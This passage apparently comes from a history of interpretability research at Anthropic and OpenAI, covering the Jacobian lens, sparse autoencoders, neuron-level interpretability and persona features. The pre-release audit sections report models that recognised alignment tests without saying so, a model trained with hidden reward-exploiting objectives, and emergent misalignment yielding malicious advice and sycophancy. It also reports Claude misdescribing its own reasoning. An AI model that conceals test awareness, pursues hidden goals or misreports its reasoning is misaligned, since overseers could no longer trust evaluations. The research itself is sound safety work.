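In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised an association between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer Sacramento.

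In another test, features for possible rhymes became active before Claude had begun the second line of a couplet. For the sum 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the answer and another computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation was wrong, which is a reason for safety researchers not to rely on a model's account of itself.

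Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens, something the 2021 framework could do for tiny models.

### The 2026 workspace results

In July 2026 the team turned to a narrower question, namely which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It doesn't need a trained dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the team calculated one for each layer ℓ:

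J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. W_U converts h_final into a score for every token. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The output is a ranked list of words that the activity at that point would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging helps separate a general tendency to mention spiders from the way a particular prompt uses them.

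Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

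The team uses the name "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity. To test whether it mattered more than the rest, the researchers split their representation of each intermediate concept into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger outside part. When they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space later, swapping it changed the answer in 6 per cent of cases.

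Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between conscious and automatic processing in people, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

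The lens is built from effects on output, so it would be expected to predict what a model reports. The results on unspoken steps are stronger evidence, because the answer there is a different word from the concept the researchers exchanged. But another test, which checked whether many tasks could use the same representation, had weaker results. The tasks included naming a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 exchanges put the expected answer first, and doubling their strength raised the number to 101. The basic lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

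Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda, who had left Anthropic and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported reproducing the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found the case for some kind of working memory overwhelming but was less convinced by the finer details. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, saw close parallels between the model and the brain, but noted that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain.

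Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders alongside the lens. Its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 included work on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour, and the June update described autoencoders that work with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Checking models before release

By this time Anthropic was using interpretability in its safety assessments. In an early trial, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

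Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined its internal representations as part of the alignment assessment. Researchers were concerned that the model might behave well because it had recognised a test. When they suppressed representations connected with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into readable descriptions. The descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it.

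Gurnee and colleagues found much the same with the Jacobian lens. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space during alignment tests, and removing those representations could reveal malicious behaviour that the tests had missed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also tried to use the J-space to improve a model by training it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

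These methods can reveal reasons to trust a good test result less. They provide much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a dangerous representation may not correspond to any word or feature that researchers can read. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda similarly expects the lens to give auditors useful hypotheses, along with many false positives, but not to catch everything important. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique does.

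### Objections to sparse autoencoders

If a dictionary lists the features a model really uses, training the autoencoder again from a different random start should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Two runs, each producing a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the open model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a complete list of the model's own concepts.

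How much runs agree depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement for autoencoders with the older penalty described above than for a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Features can also be real without being the only reasonable choice, just as one map might show a city and another its districts. And when researchers change a feature and Claude's behaviour changes as predicted, they have evidence for that feature whether or not a second run finds it. But the disagreement between runs still casts doubt on a complete inventory of features, and an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden danger needs something close to one.

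Practical comparisons have been at least as damaging to the case for sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activity using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes with and without sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets. They found no consistent advantage from autoencoders, even in situations where these ought to help, such as when data was scarce or labels were wrong. The same year, Nanda's team at DeepMind reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent better than autoencoder features, and it gave autoencoder research lower priority.

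The usual defence of dictionaries is that probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, an account of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, stresses that a dictionary can reveal features the researcher didn't expect. That is a good reason to use one to explore an unfamiliar model, but a probe is usually better and cheaper for detecting a danger that a company can already describe and label.

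*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a more basic assumption, that a feature has to be a direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A sparse autoencoder might return seven separate features for the days and hide the circle, even if the model uses the circle to work out which day is three days after Friday.

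### Cammarata's case for neurons

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's closest collaborators on the image work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. He rejects the early evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to find. Cammarata had stayed at OpenAI after the split and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

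Cammarata now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. *Zoom In* described a car feature that spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

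Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1, which he blames on the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. He trained versions with more modern architectural features, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable, though neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type. This is direct evidence, at least in this network, against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

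He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One language neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of examples might think they had nothing in common.

His main figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles:

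| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

These are estimates from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. The proportions depend on how weak a response the auditor includes and how different two uses must be to count as separate. Weak responses tend to add related subjects, so a neuron for the Titanic also responds a little to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at strong responses in smaller samples, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he included an overall score because early reviewers wanted a rough number, and that nobody should read it as precise.

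The 90 per cent figure attracted attention partly because Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable, because both the models and the methods differ. Cammarata's recheck of GPT-2 XL is a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using current AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The standard for success still changed between the two attempts, but the tools were evidently a large part of the problem in 2023.

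On November 10, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Turning off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most weak responses therefore seem to matter little, which addresses the worry about them.

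Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But this can be fairly easy, as when the passage is about Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers turned off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that replacing strong activations could undo. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

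In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to study both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

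A companion article, Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that had also counted against sparse autoencoders. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

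Many interpretability researchers were less impressed by the essay than the enthusiasts at OpenAI, some of whom called it historic. Nanda said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports, and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. That definition is the central dispute about the 90 per cent figure. Almost any collection of inputs fits some broad description, so the figure means little unless the descriptions also predict new cases. The tests by Tigges and colleagues help, but they concern a different model and don't directly check the figure.

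The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone reading a model neuron by neuron would therefore face an enormous number of them for every word, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

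Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to understand, because they have more specialised neurons and each explanation narrows down the possible explanations for neighbouring neurons. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. Olah took the opposite approach in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposing to understand small parts rigorously and gradually extend that understanding. Cammarata's approach is far more plausible now that AI agents can examine millions of neurons than it was when a handful of people spent months studying curve-detecting neurons.

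Even clear labels for every neuron might not reveal what the neurons do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron that represents pointed objects but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) judges the Goodfire work against the aims of the 2021 framework, which included anticipating safety problems in future models. Descriptions that fit ordinary text could fail in the unusual situations where a model becomes dangerous.

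Cammarata's evidence also concerns neurons, while most of Anthropic's recent work concerns the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. The Jacobian lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, and only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. The toy models predicted this arrangement for rare features, so superposition could be the right explanation for the residual stream even if it is wrong for the cat-and-car neuron.

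## Interpretability at OpenAI after Olah's team broke up

Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team still worked there in the summer of 2022, but most had moved to other subjects. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed the limitations of the company's plans, starting with too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in". It then invited researchers in those fields to apply for jobs.

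Olah's departure had therefore ended more than Olah's own work. The researchers who led the work on the curve and CLIP articles had stayed, so OpenAI still had people who knew how to do the research, but it seems to have lacked someone to lead it. OpenAI largely let its researchers choose what to work on, so a line of research could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

The 2022 plan also helps explain how OpenAI resumed interpretability research. OpenAI wanted to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually train them to do alignment research. The new interpretability work was an early test of that last goal.

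### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

On May 9, 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Cammarata had the initial idea, which was to show GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, examples that made a neuron fire and have it say what they had in common. People had done this by eye in the image work. The neurons came from GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

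The procedure has three steps, which InfoQ (2023) describes as explaining, simulating and scoring:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with the neuron's response to each token, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example of a neuron that fires for references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
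3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real responses. The closer the match, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 1.

The simulation step made it possible to score each label by how well it predicted what the neuron would do. This matters because a label can sound right and still be useless for prediction.

The team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI's announcement of the same title conceded that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers, and its explanations got worse as the model under study got larger, which was discouraging for a method meant to keep up with larger models.

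Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when the team used a stronger model to write the explanations. They also rose when the team trained the model under study with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. Goh suggested one such function, which left fewer neurons active.

Even a high-scoring explanation covered only the text that came before a neuron fired, not the neuron's effect on later layers. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. An explanation that matched a neuron's behavior on ordinary text might also fail on unusual text.

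The test has lasted better than the results, and Tigges and colleagues used a similar one in Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

A year later, the team had turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had applied to a one-layer language model in October 2023. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from the residual stream at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

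Their main change concerned how to keep most features at zero. Anthropic's training penalised the total strength of the features. Gao and colleagues kept the k strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, a technique that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013 and Goh suggested for this project:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b))

x̂ = W_d f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

As before, x is the model's activity, f holds the feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vector b shifts the data to a convenient starting point.

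Dropping the penalty removes a bias towards underestimating features. Suppose a single feature is present at strength a, and its direction has length 1. With the penalty, the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is f = a − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2. Without the penalty, the best estimate is f = a. Researchers can also set the number of active features, k, directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. However, every token then gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text.

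Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and added a training term that used dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With these changes, only 7 per cent of the 16 million features were dead. This left about 15 million working features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million.

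To measure how much of GPT-4 the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the activity at that layer with the reconstruction. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. By an older measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2 per cent of performance, but that measure compares the damage with what happens when all the activity is set to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. The first result is more informative, and it suggests that the dictionary missed much of what makes GPT-4 better than weaker models.

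The team also tried to correct a fault in its 2023 scoring. Gao had found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored highly. The score depended mostly on whether an explanation covered the cases where the neuron fired, and dropped little if it also covered cases where the neuron didn't. In 2024 the team used a tool that needed less computation to turn examples into word patterns, and measured both missed activations and false alarms. On GPT-2 small, the patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for the new features as for features trained with the penalty, with only slightly more false alarms.

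OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presents features that people can easily understand, including one for phrases about people and things being flawed. It says that many other features had no clear pattern, and that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Paulo and Belrose later found that features from the design it used were harder to reproduce in a second training run.

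The paper appeared on June 6, 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the paper's nine authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left OpenAI within the previous month. They had led the Superalignment team, which included the interpretability group. The paper's acknowledgements thank David Farhi of OpenAI for supporting the research after they left.

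### Persona features and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers next used a dictionary to study a safety problem. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know why training on flawed code had made the model malicious more generally.

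Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the problem also arose outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

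The researchers then looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They put 44 test questions to the original and fine-tuned models, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activity in turn, to see whether it began to misbehave.
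4. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models, to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.

Ten features stood out, and Wang and colleagues named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat records, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Several others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

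These features suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that training on bad car advice strengthens the characters likely to give it. Those are more likely to be villains or satirists than helpful assistants, so the model would pick up the rest of their behaviour too. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, which is separate evidence for this explanation.

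When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature also became noticeably more active before the test questions showed any misalignment. This happened with only 5 per cent bad data, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least in this case. After a model had learned insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent.

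This is the strongest evidence from OpenAI that interpretability can help with safety, because the researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing the features. It was also a fairly easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare two models that differed only by a short period of training. A company checking a new model for unknown problems usually has none of these advantages.

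Wang and colleagues said the study had raised their opinion of sparse autoencoders, in the same year that Nanda's team at DeepMind made the method a lower priority. OpenAI's problem was better suited to sparse autoencoders because nobody knew in advance what connected bad car advice with bank robbery.

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed the need for an earlier version of the model. They used prompts that sometimes led a model to a good answer and sometimes to a bad one. For each answer, they estimated how much every feature had contributed:

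contribution = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity on a token of the prompt, and ā is its average activity over many prompts. The vector g is the rate at which the model's error in predicting an answer rises as the activity changes. A feature has a high value if it is more active than usual and its activity makes that answer more likely. Subtracting the values for a good answer from those for a bad one shows which features favour the bad one.

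The 100 features chosen this way included more that could change the model's behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between two models. The researchers tried the method on a model with emergent misalignment and on another that agreed too readily with users' beliefs, and the same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political writing, and adding it to a model produces aggressive, inflammatory answers. It is unclear why it should also make a model agree with people.

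Others have since found persona features outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights. Adding single features to well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and changing these features in the misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the personas come from the original training text.

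### Models trained to have simple circuits

A dictionary can identify a feature that affects behaviour without showing how the network computes it. In November 2025, Gao returned to that problem with new co-authors in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025). They trained small models on Python code in a way that made tangled connections harder to form, rather than trying to untangle a finished model.

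After each training step, a program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training favours keeping the concept in one or two places.

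The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still choose well. It switched off the other parts by fixing each part's activity at its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same overall accuracy at predicting code.

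The clearest example concerns quotation marks. Text in Python can begin with a single or a double quotation mark, but has to end with the same kind. The model does this as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Near the end of the text, an attention head in a later layer uses the signal from the first neuron to find the opening mark.
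3. The head copies the other neuron's value from that position to the current one.
4. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

The head ignores the words in between because nearly all its attention goes to the opening mark. To use made-up numbers, suppose the first neuron's signal gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of four other tokens a score of 0. The model turns scores into attention weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. If the other neuron's value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and zero for the other tokens, the head passes on about +0.97 or −0.97, and the sign is enough to choose the closing mark.

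The full circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. It still works when the researchers switch off the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they remove the circuit. The main components also have 32 connections to the rest of the network that this task doesn't use, so they may be used for other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the parts keep the same meaning across ordinary code.

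Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake, which is better evidence than a diagram that they had understood it. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. This should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. When the researchers tried long nested lists, the model closed them with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a similar method.

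The team spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits it examined by hand, whereas Olah's team at OpenAI had spent months on curve detectors. But it chose those circuits partly because they looked simple, and it was working with models built for the purpose. The researchers were only "reasonably confident" in their explanation of the bracket circuit, whose components had hundreds of other connections.

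The method takes too much computing power for the models people actually use. In a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers call their models "extremely expensive to train and deploy". According to the paper, they need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match ordinary ones in efficiency, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

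The researchers suggest two ways to make the method useful despite this. They could build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in stronger models. They could also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges translating between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

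OpenAI released the models, so others could test them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the models' non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. Olah's original plan of reading the weights directly seems to work on these models, but only because OpenAI trained them to be readable this way.

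### The new team and its debt to Anthropic

OpenAI rebuilt its interpretability research mostly with new people. Of the nine people who wrote the Circuits thread, only Cammarata and Goh co-wrote any of the new papers, and neither co-wrote the 2025 ones.

| Published | Subject | Number of authors | From the Circuits thread | From earlier papers in this table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-2 neurons | 10 | Cammarata, Goh | None |
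| June 2024 | GPT-4 features | 9 | Goh | Gao, Goh, Leike, Sutskever, Tillman, Wu |
| June 2025 | Persona features | 9 | None | Dupré la Tour, Mossing |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse models | 6 | None | Gao, Mossing |

The old team still played an important part in the restart. Cammarata came up with the 2023 project and built some of its first tools. Goh made useful technical suggestions for both that project and the GPT-4 dictionary. William Saunders and Jeffrey Wu led the 2023 work, and Wu managed the main researchers in 2024.

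By November 2025 the team was led by Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who had worked on the 2023 paper, according to an MIT Technology Review passage quoted by mishka_discord (2025). In *Dan Mossing*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Mossing says he prefers simple, practical methods aimed at making models safer. In an undated job advertisement, OpenAI also expresses interest in engineering models whose representations are easier to understand, which fits the work on sparse weights.

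Olah's team chose one network and tried to understand all of it, inspecting neurons by hand. The later researchers have tended to start with a tool or a particular problem. They had GPT-4 inspect neurons, used a dictionary to investigate one kind of misbehaviour, and changed how a model was trained to make its circuits simpler. This last project, on sparse circuits, is closest to the work of Olah's team because it traces a computation through individual neurons and weights.

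OpenAI also drew heavily on Anthropic's published research. In 2024, Gao and colleagues took their baseline autoencoder from Anthropic's work on the one-layer transformer, and one of their methods for studying larger dictionaries from an Anthropic update that April. Wang and colleagues cited Anthropic's earlier comparisons of models before and after training. The 2025 work on sparse weights starts from Anthropic's superposition hypothesis, and Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* had already described an attempt to make neurons easier to interpret by changing a model's architecture. Olah is acknowledged in the 2023, 2024 and sparse-weights papers, so the exchange continued in private discussions as well as in print.

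The OpenAI and Anthropic teams disagree about what makes a good circuit. In their paper on sparse weights, Gao and colleagues object that methods such as Anthropic's circuit tracing leave complicated computations hidden inside units that researchers only partly understand. The circuits may then partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. The criticism is fair, because circuit tracing replaces part of the model with a substitute. But Anthropic applied its method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model with real users, while OpenAI's cleaner circuits come from small models that complete Python code.

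### How long OpenAI took to rebuild

Counting from Olah's departure at the end of December 2020, the answer depends on which result marks the end of the gap.

| Test | Result that meets it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First result from a new team | GPT-2 neurons, May 2023 | About 28 months |
| An established team studying OpenAI's leading models | GPT-4 features, June 2024 | About 41 months |
| New results on circuits | Weight-sparse models, November 2025 | About 58 months |

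The publication gap, measured to the new team's first result, was about 28 months. The 2023 team counts as new, even though Cammarata and Goh were on both teams, because eight of its ten authors had not written for the Circuits thread, two of those eight led the project, and most of the old team's research had stopped in between. Anthropic took about 12 months to publish its first circuits research on language models, less than half as long as OpenAI's gap.

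The research itself was interrupted for less time. OpenAI was still advertising for interpretability researchers in August 2022, 20 months after Olah left, and published the GPT-2 work less than nine months later. Since that project must have begun some time before publication, serious work probably resumed about two years after he left.

June 2024 is a better date than 2023 for the rebuilding of OpenAI's interpretability programme. The 2023 paper could have been a one-off experiment in automating research, and most of its explanations failed. By June 2024, OpenAI had a named interpretability team, and six of the 2023 authors had produced another major result, this time studying GPT-4 instead of a four-year-old model. The research also continued after the two executives above it had left, whereas Olah's team had not survived similar departures in 2021.

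OpenAI's interpretability research can count as resumed before it returned to circuits, since Anthropic's main results in 2023 and 2024 were dictionaries of features and its programme had plainly not lapsed. OpenAI took 58 months to return to Olah's original question, and it did so with models that Olah's team would have had no reason to build.

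## Reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's interpretability research lapsed after the split, but its work on human feedback continued without a break. In September 2020, three months before Amodei left, the Reflection team published a paper on summarising Reddit posts. By January 2022, OpenAI was offering customers versions of GPT-3 trained in much the same way. In the meantime, Anthropic had developed its own human-feedback research without anyone from the Reflection team.

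### Learning to summarise from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because the quality of a summary is hard to measure without human judgement. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, measures overlap with a human-written summary and often doesn't match readers' judgements.

The team started with a language model and trained it to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers then made about 64,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same post, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the summarising model to earn higher scores from the reward model.

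The reward model gives each summary a single number, r. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here x is the post, y₊ is the summary the labeller preferred and y₋ is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73 per cent, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference affects the loss, so the team shifted all the scores by the same amount to make the human-written summaries average zero.

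The reinforcement learning doesn't use r on its own. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

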